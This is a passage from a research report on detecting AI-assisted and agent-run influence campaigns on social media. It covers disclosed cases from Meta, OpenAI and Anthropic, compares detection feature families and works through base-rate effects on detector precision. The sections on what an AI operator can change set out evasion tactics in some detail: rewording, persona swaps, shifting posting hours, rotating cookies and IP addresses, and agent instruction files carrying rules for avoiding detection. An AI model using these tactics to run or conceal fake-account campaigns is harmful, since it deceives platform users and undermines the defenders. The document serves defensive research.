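The same report covers an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts aimed at Americans. The network may be one of the campaigns in the Times investigation, but Meta says that "operators" ran the accounts and AI made some of the content, and never describes the network as agent-run. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) also mentions AI-made memes but not agents.

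The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme pages with anti-Republican posts and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also tagged real journalists and politicians. The operators proposed joint posts to prominent political figures and news outlets by direct message, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded.

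About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. The Iranian network of about 300 accounts and Pages that Meta removed at the end of 2025 had about 41,000 Instagram followers, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The newer network had almost twice as many followers, though it was roughly an eighth of the size. Meta nevertheless called the newer network's engagement "meaningful but limited".

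Small networks like this are hard to find by looking for coordination, because each account has few partners. Frequent tagging of politicians might help a detector that counts mentions, but ordinary activists tag politicians too. Meta could also see that the operators connected only through proxy and hosting services in the United States and Canada. These services hid the link to Iran, but an account that never uses an ordinary home or mobile connection may look odd to a platform.

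The personas differed in city and occupation. Meta does not describe any of them changing purpose later, so the case provides no evidence about detecting such a change.

### What is public about China

US officials attributed one set of agent-run accounts to state-backed Chinese groups. Meta's August report adds no details about these accounts, because none of the influence networks it describes came from China. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) still listed China, Russia and Iran as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations.

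More is known about two groups of ChatGPT users that OpenAI banned in June. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that both likely originated in China. One group, which the company named "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

People still did much of the work in the activity that OpenAI describes. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and also used it to extract usernames, add links and arrange data for spreadsheets. They used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. Operators whose agents ran everything would have less need to prepare spreadsheets by hand. These cases therefore show steps towards automation, but they can't be used to fill in the missing details of the Chinese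 agent campaign.

### OpenAI's October cases

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI exposed two operations in which people still did much of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

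The Russian operators set up a fake institute called the Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they controlled it through an invented person and recruited local staff, who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

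Even a perfect account detector would have had trouble with this operation. The local researchers were real people, so labelling their accounts genuine would have been correct, but the operation was deceptive about who employed them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. They also used it to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. A detector could have looked for similarities among the comments, but most of the successful deception took place in emails to editors.

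OpenAI had much better evidence than any of these public traces. The Russian operators mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and connected through virtual private networks, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that these updates provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Posting hours and writing style can suggest that accounts belong together, but an internal report can reveal what the operators were trying to do and for whom.

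### Instructions that outlast a campaign

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can similarly observe how its users work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators who keep their methods in files that an AI agent reads when it starts work. The files contain political doctrine, banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. Some operators reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and the people producing the content didn't need to know one another.

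When the football fan account starts arguing about an election, such a file could change less than anything else about the account. An operator might rewrite the persona and keep the rules on evasion. The AI company could recognise the repeated rules, but a platform would see only the resulting posts.

One of the operations changed its politics to suit the client. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation had about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on their stories. Claude wrote articles or rewrote real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

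The operation revealed its coordination on 11 September 2025, when its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for different regions. Schoch and colleagues' rule, which looks for identical text posted within one minute, could have missed this. A method that compares meaning over several hours, like the one tested on Telegram, would probably have caught it. Other clues hardly depended on who the client was. The agency had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together, and most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025.

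Another operation sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that presented its platform as a tool against disinformation. The developers used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software first ran each account for a while to make it look real, and it regularly replaced the cookies and IP addresses that a platform might use to link accounts. Customers could set how many artificial views a post should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

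This was extensive automation, but Anthropic does not report that a language model decided what each account would do, and ordinary software can follow a warm-up schedule. Such a schedule would weaken a detector that relies on account age or the first few actions, like the one tested on Reddit. The move from warm-up to campaigning might show up as a change in behaviour, unless the operator made it gradual.

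### How investigators found them

| Case | Who found it | What they disclosed about how |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns | US officials and security experts | Who they blamed, not what revealed the accounts |
| IntelEye | US officials and security experts | The same |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | Meta | A wider investigation in the region, with no specific signal named |
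| Iranian meme accounts | Meta | An internal investigation, with no specific signal named |
| Earlier Iranian network | Meta | Coordinated behaviour and links to known operations |
| French agency's network | Anthropic | Nearly identical articles within three minutes |
| Malaysian platform | Anthropic | Its own monitoring of Claude |

None of these disclosures mentions a classifier trained on old campaigns and applied to a new one. Such a classifier could have contributed without being mentioned, especially at Meta, which attributes its detections in general to behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Companies also have reason to be vague, since people who run fake accounts read their reports.

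Meta describes a different approach to Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks, for which it builds campaign-specific defences. The operators have responded by adding several smaller campaigns with different tactics and targets. Meta still linked these campaigns to the same Russian organisations, partly through shared contractors and similar ways of redirecting web links. An operator using AI agents could create such variants faster, but might keep using the same contractors.

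The table includes only operations that somebody caught. Publishing the same story on many sites within three minutes is a mistake that another operator could avoid by spreading the articles over a week. The known cases therefore probably make detection look easier than it is. They may also make agents look less capable than they are, because the table leaves out any accounts that stayed hidden.

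### Why open-weight models hide the prompts

When an operator uses ChatGPT or Claude, every instruction passes through computers that the model's developer controls. The developer can scan the instructions for signs of misuse, compare them across users, close accounts and warn the platforms, sometimes before the first fake account posts anything.

If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer cannot scan the prompts or close an account. Edelson points out that no technology company can switch such a model off.

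The loss may be partial, because an operator might ask Claude to write the software that manages the accounts and then use a downloaded model to write the posts. Anthropic could still see the operation being built, as it did in the Malaysian case, but not what the accounts said later. Some open-weight models are also available as an online service, and the company running the service could see the prompts. DeepSeek offers both options, and the reports do not establish which one IntelEye used.

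This also biases the evidence about how operators work. OpenAI finds people using ChatGPT for parts of a campaign because those are the people it can see. Operators who want agents to run everything have a strong reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. The October cases show that human-run operations were still common enough for OpenAI to find two, but they can't show how rare agent-run operations are.

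### How widespread agents are

Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen malicious actors use agents extensively at scale. The Times investigation followed within weeks. Both can be right, because a few thousand accounts is a small number on platforms with billions of users, and the officials may have known about accounts that Meta did not.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of X, supports the view that agents were still uncommon. It used machine learning to identify covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each side, with no major increase over time, and the number of posts they made fell by half. The company concluded that operators were not widely using agents to create accounts and were instead reusing old accounts for new campaigns. For example, one account from 2024 that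 presented itself as American later shared a video attacking Armenia's prime minister.

The accounts had also become harder to recognise by their habits. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The median pro-Russian account used six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with the help of AI translation. A detector trained on the posting hours and language of the 2024 accounts would have had to handle changes in both within two years, even if people were still running the accounts.

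However, the study could easily have missed the kind of account that matters most here. Its models averaged 86% precision and 83% recall, but only for the kinds of accounts it set out to find. Two Six Technologies counted accounts that lasted over time and at least sometimes posted openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It excluded accounts made to spread a single narrative and deep-cover accounts that discussed only another country's politics. It would not have counted agents that posed as Israeli voters for a month and never mentioned Russia or China, however many there were.

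## What each kind of feature measures and what an AI operator can change

A detector trained on one operator's accounts can recognise another's only if the two sets have something in common. Shared habits are a weak basis because either operator can drop them, so a feature carries over reliably only if it measures a constraint that both operators face. For example, if the Russian trolls on Reddit seldom replied because replies took paid staff longer, an account's share of replies measures the cost of labour. That feature should carry over to other operators who pay staff, but not to one whose replies cost almost nothing.

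Even then, the feature may be useless, because it will also flag real people if they face the same constraint. For example, charity appeals have to repeat their message, just as every fake-account campaign does.

A constraint on the operator can also remain after a feature stops detecting it. A search for copied text fails if a model rewords every post, but the campaign still has to repeat its message, so comparing the posts' meanings may still reveal the repetition.

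### Which limits AI removes

Wages, office hours, language skill and shared tools limited what troll farms could do. A language model removes most of the labour cost of each message, works at any hour and writes fluently in many languages. It also reduces the need for shared tools, since agents can do without an imitation Twitter app, but some system still has to store their instructions, passwords and targets.

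An AI operator still depends on a controlling system, and its accounts still share a goal. It also has to obtain those accounts, connect them to other users, and get people to see the campaign's messages.

Accounts are cheap, but the total cost grows with the number an operator buys. Resellers offered old accounts for a few dollars each at the time of the Hong Kong operation, and IntelEye says only about a tenth of the 10,000 it bought worked. If each purchased account cost $3, each working one would cost $30, and 200 working accounts would cost $6,000. A government or a firm with paying clients could easily afford that.

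Genuine followers are harder to get. An operator can make its accounts follow one another, as fox8's did, but it can't control whether strangers follow them. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier research on fake accounts, which found that features of an account's neighbours, such as their average number of followers, were difficult to evade.

### The feature families compared

In this table, "outsiders" are researchers who can collect the public posts, which has become difficult.

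| Family | Constraint it measures | What changes under AI | Cost of varying it | Who can compute it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile data | Accounts and followers take time or money to obtain | The model can rewrite names and descriptions, but not an account's age | None for text, some for old accounts, more for real followers | Outsiders, platforms | Mixed: F1 of 96% for Saeed and colleagues, but 60–87% in *ALETHEIA* |
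| Posting times | Staff shifts, the audience's waking hours | Shifts disappear, but the audience still sleeps | Almost none | Outsiders, platforms | Weak: F1 of 89% for Saeed and colleagues, within single campaigns |
| Writing style | Language skill | Foreign speakers' mistakes disappear, but the model's own style may remain | Almost none | Outsiders, platforms | Weak on unfamiliar models: AUC of 71–72% on fox8 for Trokhymovych and colleagues |
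| Posting software | Shared tools | Agents need no special posting app | Low | On X, only the platform | Weak: F1 of 64% for Saeed and colleagues |
| Action sequences | The effort of replying | Replies become cheap | Little labour, but sometimes reach | Outsiders, platforms | Good for one Russian operator: macro-F1 of 94.9% for Schneider and colleagues |
| Coordination | Staff who copy to save effort, a common goal | Copying becomes unnecessary, but mutual promotion still helps | None for wording, reach for promotion | Outsiders who can collect a whole group's activity, platforms | Good for human-run campaigns: 74% recall for Schoch and colleagues |
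| Shared meaning | A common goal | Little, because the message must recur | Fewer repetitions | The same | Good for loud planted campaigns, poor for quiet ones, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis found |
| Behaviour change | The need to reuse accounts | A new persona takes minutes, but accounts still cost money | New accounts or a slow change | Outsiders with old records, platforms | Untested on new campaigns: F1 of 88% for Ariyarathne and colleagues, within known ones |
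| Devices and logins | One controlling system | Little | Money for separate devices and connections | Platforms | Companies' case reports, without error rates |

One feature can reflect two constraints that AI affects differently. For example, the Reddit trolls' busiest hours fit both an afternoon shift in St Petersburg and the start of the day in America. If the peak came from the shift, an AI operator would not have to keep the same hours. If it came from trying to reach Americans, an AI operator would have the same reason to post then, but the peak would do little to help a detector because ordinary Americans also post at those hours.

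An operator who rewrites only an account's persona may leave its mix of actions unchanged, although the operator could change that too. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis told their simulated Telegram channels what share of posts to forward, or to devote to the conflict, the channels' behaviour changed unpredictably or not at all, so the researchers had to control those rates outside the model.

*Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018), a study of ten million posts by about 5,500 Russian and Iranian troll accounts, had already concluded that the accounts' behaviour was inconsistent over time, which made automatic detection difficult. In fox8, Ariyarathne and colleagues found that the accounts' actions varied about as much as real people's did, while the kinds of content they posted varied more. A detector that measured only changes in actions would have had little basis for telling them apart from real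 people.

Features that are easy to vary may also fail soon after a platform starts acting on them. Xiong and colleagues describe attackers who alter their content with little effort and quickly probe what a platform detects. Defenders have to spend resources checking alarms, and they lose users' trust when the alarms are wrong.

### Does evasion still weaken a campaign?

Saeed and colleagues expected evasion to make campaigns less effective because operators would need more labour without scheduling services and would reach fewer people without mutual retweets. An AI agent that posts by itself removes the need for extra labour but doesn't restore the lost reach.

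AI makes it easy for an operator to vary wording, language, persona and posting hours, and these changes don't necessarily reduce the accounts' audience. Rewording may even help the operator, because readers are then less likely to notice that many accounts are posting the same thing.

Other changes still reduce reach. Accounts that stop promoting one another lose their first audience. On Reddit, a new thread is visible at once, whereas a reply's visibility depends on how popular the discussion is. The fox8 accounts existed partly to promote three websites, so removing the links would have defeated that purpose.

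Repeating a message less often may reduce a campaign's persuasiveness as well as its reach. Schneider and colleagues cite research on the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to judge a claim more accurate after seeing it repeatedly. A campaign that cuts its messages from four a day to one loses three-quarters of its output unless it uses four times as many accounts. The model can write for the extra accounts at almost no cost, but the operator still has to obtain them.

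Nobody has tested whether forty quiet channels would be easier to find than ten loud ones. The semantic detector used on Telegram would probably gain little from the extra thirty, because it counts only a channel's five strongest ties. A detector that counted all of a channel's weak ties might do better, although news channels also have many weak ties.

How much a campaign loses by spreading its posts over time depends on its aim. According to Schneider and colleagues, a tweet can receive half of its attention within 24 minutes. Accounts that post together can therefore make a subject look popular for a short time, and staggering the posts sacrifices this effect. But staggered posts also reach people who log on at different hours, so a campaign that wants steady exposure may lose nothing.

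Even mutual promotion may matter less if real users repeat the message. In the simulated version of Telegram, other channels forwarded posts from one campaign only two to five times, but 15 of them wrote their own versions of its claims, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in another. A detector that tracked forwards would have missed most of that spread. The simulated channels were unusually similar, so real ones might be less likely to repeat a claim. Still, the older argument about evasion now holds only for tactics that bring an audience, and it is uncertain how much a campaign would lose by giving those up.

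### Two hundred accounts in two campaigns

Suppose an operator runs 200 accounts on X, and a language model writes every post. In March the accounts pose as football fans and argue in English against a new stadium. In May the operator gives them new names and descriptions, and they argue in Spanish about an election, posting at different hours than in March. No one has identified the accounts as fake, but a researcher has their public records for both months.

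For comparison, suppose 200 members of a real supporters' club in a bilingual city opposed the same stadium in March and supported a candidate in May. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Operator, March | Operator, May | Club, March | Club, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in English | 97% | 2% | 60% | 55% |
| Busiest hours (UTC) | 18–23 | 11–16 | 17–22 | 17–22 |
| Replies as a share of actions | 81% | 79% | 52% | 45% |
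| Pairs of accounts that commented on the same post at least five times | 30% | 28% | 12% | 9% |
| Posts that match another member's in meaning within six hours | 25% | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| Accounts that changed both name and main language in one week | 0 | 194 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier trained on the March accounts' language, posting hours, style and profile text would flag English-speaking football fans who post in the evening, and would probably miss the same accounts in May. Their share of replies and pattern of comments hardly change, because the operator rewrote the personas but kept the software that chooses actions and targets.

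The researcher could also list each account's ten closest partners, meaning the accounts that most often commented on the same posts. Two unrelated lists of ten, drawn from the other 199 accounts, would have on average

10 × 10 / 199 = 0.5

names in common. If the March and May lists have seven in common, the group has almost certainly kept its internal organisation. That links the two campaigns, but it does not show deception. Club members might also keep seven of their ten partners, because people stay friends when the subject changes.

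Shared meaning doesn't separate the groups well either. The club's members all oppose the stadium, so they say similar things about it. On the night the council approves the plan, they might all comment on the same few posts and look more coordinated than the operator's accounts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and hashtags often produce this kind of aligned activity through emotion or shared identity, without deliberate strategy.

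In the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, a tenth of forwards came within about two minutes of the original post. Posts that at least four channels forwarded became 61% more common between the spring of 2025 and the summer, which included the Iran–Israel war. A synchrony threshold that suited the spring could have raised many false alarms in June.

The clearest difference is that 194 of the operator's accounts changed both name and language in the same week, while only one club member did. Supporters might all add a slogan to their names before a match, but they would seldom all switch languages too. The researcher has this clue only because the operator reused the accounts and changed them together. If the operator had obtained 200 new accounts for May, the researcher would have no earlier behaviour to compare and no list of old partners. The researcher would see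 two groups with similar habits, but unconnected operators using the same software might also produce that similarity.

*TROLLMAGNIFIER* shows that similarity to a known group can still be useful. Saeed and colleagues used known Russian trolls on Reddit to find 1,248 other accounts that behaved like them, assuming that accounts under one controller resemble and interact with one another. The method needs a set of known trolls to start from, so it would not work in the stadium example, where nobody has identified the March accounts.

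### What only a platform can see

The public measures can't easily distinguish the operator from the club because each group has a common goal and wants attention. But only the operator runs 200 accounts from one system. A platform may see that system directly, for example if dozens of accounts log in from the same server or share a recovery phone number. The club's members mostly have their own phones and home connections.

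Researchers used this idea long before language models. Saeed and colleagues describe *EvilCohort*, a system that looked for groups of accounts accessed from the same IP addresses. Such a system does not analyze the posts, so a new persona or language would not affect it.

Unrelated accounts may also share an IP address because their users live in one dormitory or use the same mobile network. Operators can buy separate connections, which the Malaysian platform's developers planned for by having their software rotate cookies and addresses. This takes money and upkeep for every account, whereas a new persona takes one instruction. Login data are therefore more expensive to disguise than writing style, but an operator with a large budget can still weaken the signal.

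Recruiting real people would weaken it much further. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-run influence campaigns, describes "cyborg propaganda", in which human accounts distribute centrally shaped AI content. Each person has a genuine account, a phone and perhaps years of ordinary posts. A platform could still notice the repeated message, but the login records would look like the club's.

### What outside researchers can obtain

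Outsiders have lost several sources of public data. Free research access to Twitter ended in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

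The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a legal route to data from services with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that Article 40(12) covers public data, while Article 40(4) lets "vetted researchers" request non-public data, such as records of what users saw and what the platform moderated.

Progress on researchers' access to public data has been partial. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on this access. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X agreed to give eligible researchers free access and to lift its contractual ban on their scraping (automatically collecting) public data from the site. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises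 the Commission, considered the plan insufficient.

Official access also leaves out much of what users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections with what the companies' research tools returned. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Accounts with as few followers as those in fox8 would probably fall below any such minimum.

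The omissions affect some feature families more than others:

- **Profile and content data:** TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The missing fields on the two platforms included labels for AI-made content.
- **Behaviour change:** Between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and about twice that share of political posts. A researcher who starts late may have no earlier behaviour to compare.
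- **Coordination:** Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, and the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all. That makes it hard to map networks of accounts that mostly comment, like several of those reported in 2026.

Non-public data could fill some of these gaps, but researchers had obtained none by September 2026. The Commission set out the procedure for access in July 2025, in rules that it says open platforms' internal data to research on systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). Its guidance says applicants must belong to a research institution, study those risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). They must also meet conditions on data security and independence from commercial interests.

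One team applied for data access on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied almost four months later and found that the application failed five of seven conditions, including proof that the applicants were eligible researchers (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An EU official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) summarised a conference talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved no applications.

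If researchers' applications are approved, moderation records may be the most useful data they get. These records could provide recent examples of fake accounts, which X no longer publishes, but only of accounts that platforms had caught. It is unclear whether regulators would also release login or device data, which can identify real people. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, so studying the agent-run campaigns on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok would require several applications.

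## How rarity changes what an alarm means

The stadium example compared 200 fake accounts with 200 genuine ones. On a real platform, genuine accounts may outnumber fake ones by a thousand to one or more, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, therefore depends on the proportion of accounts that are fake (the base rate) as well as on the detector.

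### Counting the alarms

The formula for precision comes from counting accounts. Suppose a detector examines *N* accounts, and a share *b* of them are trolls. It flags *N* × *b* × recall trolls and *N* × (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate genuine users. Precision is the number of flagged trolls divided by the number of all flagged accounts, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*b* × recall) / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate)

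The best version of the 2024 Twitter detector caught 94% of trolls in unseen campaigns and wrongly flagged 1.75% of genuine users. In a million accounts that included 1,000 trolls, it would flag 940 trolls and about 17,500 genuine users, so about 5% of the flagged accounts would be trolls. With 10,000 trolls, it would flag 9,400 of them and about 17,300 genuine users, and 35% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

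Most other versions flagged none of the 629 genuine accounts in the test. If the actual false-positive rate were 0.5%, the chance of flagging none of them would be 0.995⁶²⁹, or about 4%, so a rate just under 0.5% remains plausible. At 0.5%, the million accounts would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and precision with 1,000 trolls would be about 16%. That estimate is generous because it assumes the 94% recall of the version that flagged 11 genuine users.

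Saeed and colleagues flagged 116 of 2,696 users of an imitation Android app. If their detector wrongly flags 1.75% of users, about 47 of those flags would be false, a precision of about 60%. That figure is only an illustration, because there could be anywhere from 24 to 84 false flags given the uncertainty in the 1.75% rate. The app users also differed from the random controls, and if the detector wrongly flagged 4.3% of them, all 116 flags could be false.

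When trolls are this rare, better recall does little for precision. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained a detector against simulated agents that learned to evade it by choosing the emotion, type and timing of their posts. In tests on 20 Twitter campaigns, their detector missed 65% fewer adaptive agents than one trained only on archived campaigns, with a similar false-alarm rate. Its F1 on unseen actors was 81%, compared with 62%. This is progress towards campaign-agnostic detection, but suppose such training raised recall from 60% to 86% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1.75%. With 1,000 trolls in a million accounts, precision would rise only from 3.3% to 4.7%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 6.4%.

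### Test sets with too many trolls

Researchers often test detectors on data in which fake accounts are common. Saeed and colleagues developed theirs on equal numbers of trolls and genuine users, and even their unbalanced test had one troll for every 15 genuine accounts. For their behaviour-change method, Ariyarathne and colleagues also used one control per campaign account. Its average precision of 89% and recall of 88% imply that it wrongly flagged about one genuine account in nine. At the same error rates, if 1,000 of a million accounts were trolls, fewer than 1% of the accounts it flagged would be trolls.

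Training on equal numbers of trolls and ordinary accounts is reasonable, because a classifier trained on very few trolls may fail to detect them. But precision and F1 scores from a balanced test set shouldn't be expected to hold on a live platform, where trolls are much rarer. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when a test set contains too many examples of the rare class.

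AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reveal the problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows that the precision of a single defence against deepfake attacks can vary more than tenfold between base rates while its AUC stays the same. It recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

Larger control groups do not necessarily solve the problem, because their size depends on how researchers collected them. The data that Pantè and colleagues used included 3,898 campaign accounts and 10,876 controls for the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns, but 29 campaign accounts and 19,481 controls for the Qatari campaign. A detector with 94% recall and a 1.75% false-positive rate would have 95% precision on the Egyptian and Emirati data and 7% on the Qatari data.

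Some detectors have an assumed base rate built in. A classifier that follows the rules of probability labels an account a bot only if

p(bot) × p(evidence | bot) > p(human) × p(evidence | human)

Here p(bot) is the assumed base rate, and p(evidence | bot) is the probability that a bot would show this evidence. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) points out that one of Botometer's scores assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, while another assumes 15%. Raising the score needed to flag an account amounts to assuming that bots are rarer. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) describes a detector that prompts a language model with the assumption that campaign accounts are rare. This may make the model more cautious, but the prompt doesn't specify how rare they are.

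Rarity can also distort estimates of how many trolls a detector misses. Saeed and colleagues checked 20 accounts that their detector, *TROLLMAGNIFIER*, had not flagged, judged up to two of them to be trolls, and estimated a false-negative rate of 10%. But that is the share of unflagged accounts that were trolls, and a false-negative rate is the share of all trolls that went unflagged. If the detector had left 10,000 accounts unflagged and 10% of them were trolls, it would have missed 1,000 trolls. Its false-negative rate would then be 44% even if all 1,248 accounts it flagged were trolls.

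### Which genuine accounts to test

A measured false-positive rate applies only to people like the controls. The test is harder if the controls are very active genuine users, such as campaigners, journalists and devoted football fans, because they resemble a campaign more than the average user does. Fans also often coordinate, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* gives online fandoms as an example of harmless coordination.

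Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of very active users and 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million genuine users, 50,000 of them very active, it would raise 5,000 false alarms about the active users and 4,750 about the others. A test on active users would show which users are most at risk, but its 10% false-positive rate would be about ten times the platform average. Testers should therefore measure the two groups separately and weight the results by group size to estimate the overall rate.

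Very active controls can be a problem in training because a classifier may succeed by flagging quiet accounts. The trolls in the 2024 study already posted less than the controls, and even busier controls would make this easier. Matching controls to trolls by activity, as Schneider and colleagues did on Reddit, is safer. Seckin and colleagues matched by hashtag and date instead, but acknowledged that what makes a good control group is debatable.

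### How many accounts are fake

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts on Facebook made up about 4% of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. According to Social Media Today, the estimate had long stood at 5% before falling to 3% and then rising to 4%.

At a base rate of 5%, the 2024 detector would have a precision of 74%, but Meta's definition of a fake account covers much more than troll accounts. According to the fake-account page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, fake accounts include personal profiles that people created for a business or a pet, and many others come from spammers seeking money.

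The influence networks that Meta reports are tiny compared with the total number of fake accounts it acts against. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) reported acting against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. The six covert networks in its latest threat report at the time had a total of about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts. The networks in its August report had a total of about 470 Facebook accounts and 1,243 Instagram accounts, most of them from the Israeli "Mother-Child" operation.

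Removal totals are poor estimates of the base rate too. Meta removes many accounts within minutes of their creation, so its totals largely reflect how many fake accounts people create. Those totals fell from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million two quarters later. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* adds that Meta no longer publishes Facebook's monthly user numbers, so outsiders can't easily compare removals with the platform's size.

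Suppose a platform has two billion users and 145,000 troll accounts, a hundred times the 1,450 Facebook accounts in Meta's evidence. The 2024 detector would flag about 136,000 trolls and 35 million genuine users, so only 0.4% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

However, fake accounts can be common in one part of a platform. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese-language part of X and classified 734,173 as coordinated and 330,977 as not coordinated. X later suspended 97% of the coordinated accounts, but also 22% of a sample of the others. The reasons are not public, so the suspensions don't prove the classification was right. If about 69% of these accounts were fake, a detector with the 2024 error rates would have 99% precision on them.

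Researchers disagree about what share of all Twitter accounts are spam or bots. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) found that earlier studies put the share between about 9% and 21%, and considered these estimates reliable. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* calls this kind of estimate circular, because researchers who expect many bots choose a low threshold and so find many.

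The objection is strong, because false alarms alone can produce numbers like these. One of the studies in Ferrara's survey estimated that 9–15% of active English-speaking accounts were bots. In a separate test on labelled accounts, its detector had a false-positive rate of 15%. At that rate, a population without any bots would appear to be 15% bots. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for this:

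base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

But the correction is unreliable when the share of accounts flagged is close to the false-positive rate. If a detector with 89% recall flags 16% of accounts, the estimated base rate is 1.4% if the false-positive rate is 15%, and 2.7% if it is 14%.

### The base rate for AI-operated accounts

The figures reported in 2026 for accounts run by AI agents come from individual cases, such as IntelEye's, which involved about 1,000 accounts. They are too incomplete to provide a base rate, because investigators can count only the accounts they have found.

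The rate also differs by topic and can change within days. Suppose 1,000 agents join an election discussion with 199,000 genuine users. They would make up 0.5% of the accounts, and a detector with the 2024 error rates would have a precision of 21%. If the operator moved half of them to football the next week, precision in the election discussion would fall to 12%. On a platform the operator did not use, every alarm about these agents would be false. The rate can also jump when an operator activates dormant accounts, of which Meta found 575,000 in Pakistan.

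These examples assume that the detector catches 94% of AI-operated accounts, which nobody has shown. If it caught only 30% of the 1,000 agents, precision in the election discussion would be 8%.

### Genuine accounts that use AI

The genuine accounts are changing too. Some are bots that disclose they are automated, such as an account that posts temperatures from a weather station. Mannocci and colleagues note that such bots can be neutral or benign, so treating a high bot score as proof of deception causes false alarms. Testers should give disclosed bots their own category, because counting them as covert would inflate the detector's successes and leaving them out would hide how often it flags them.

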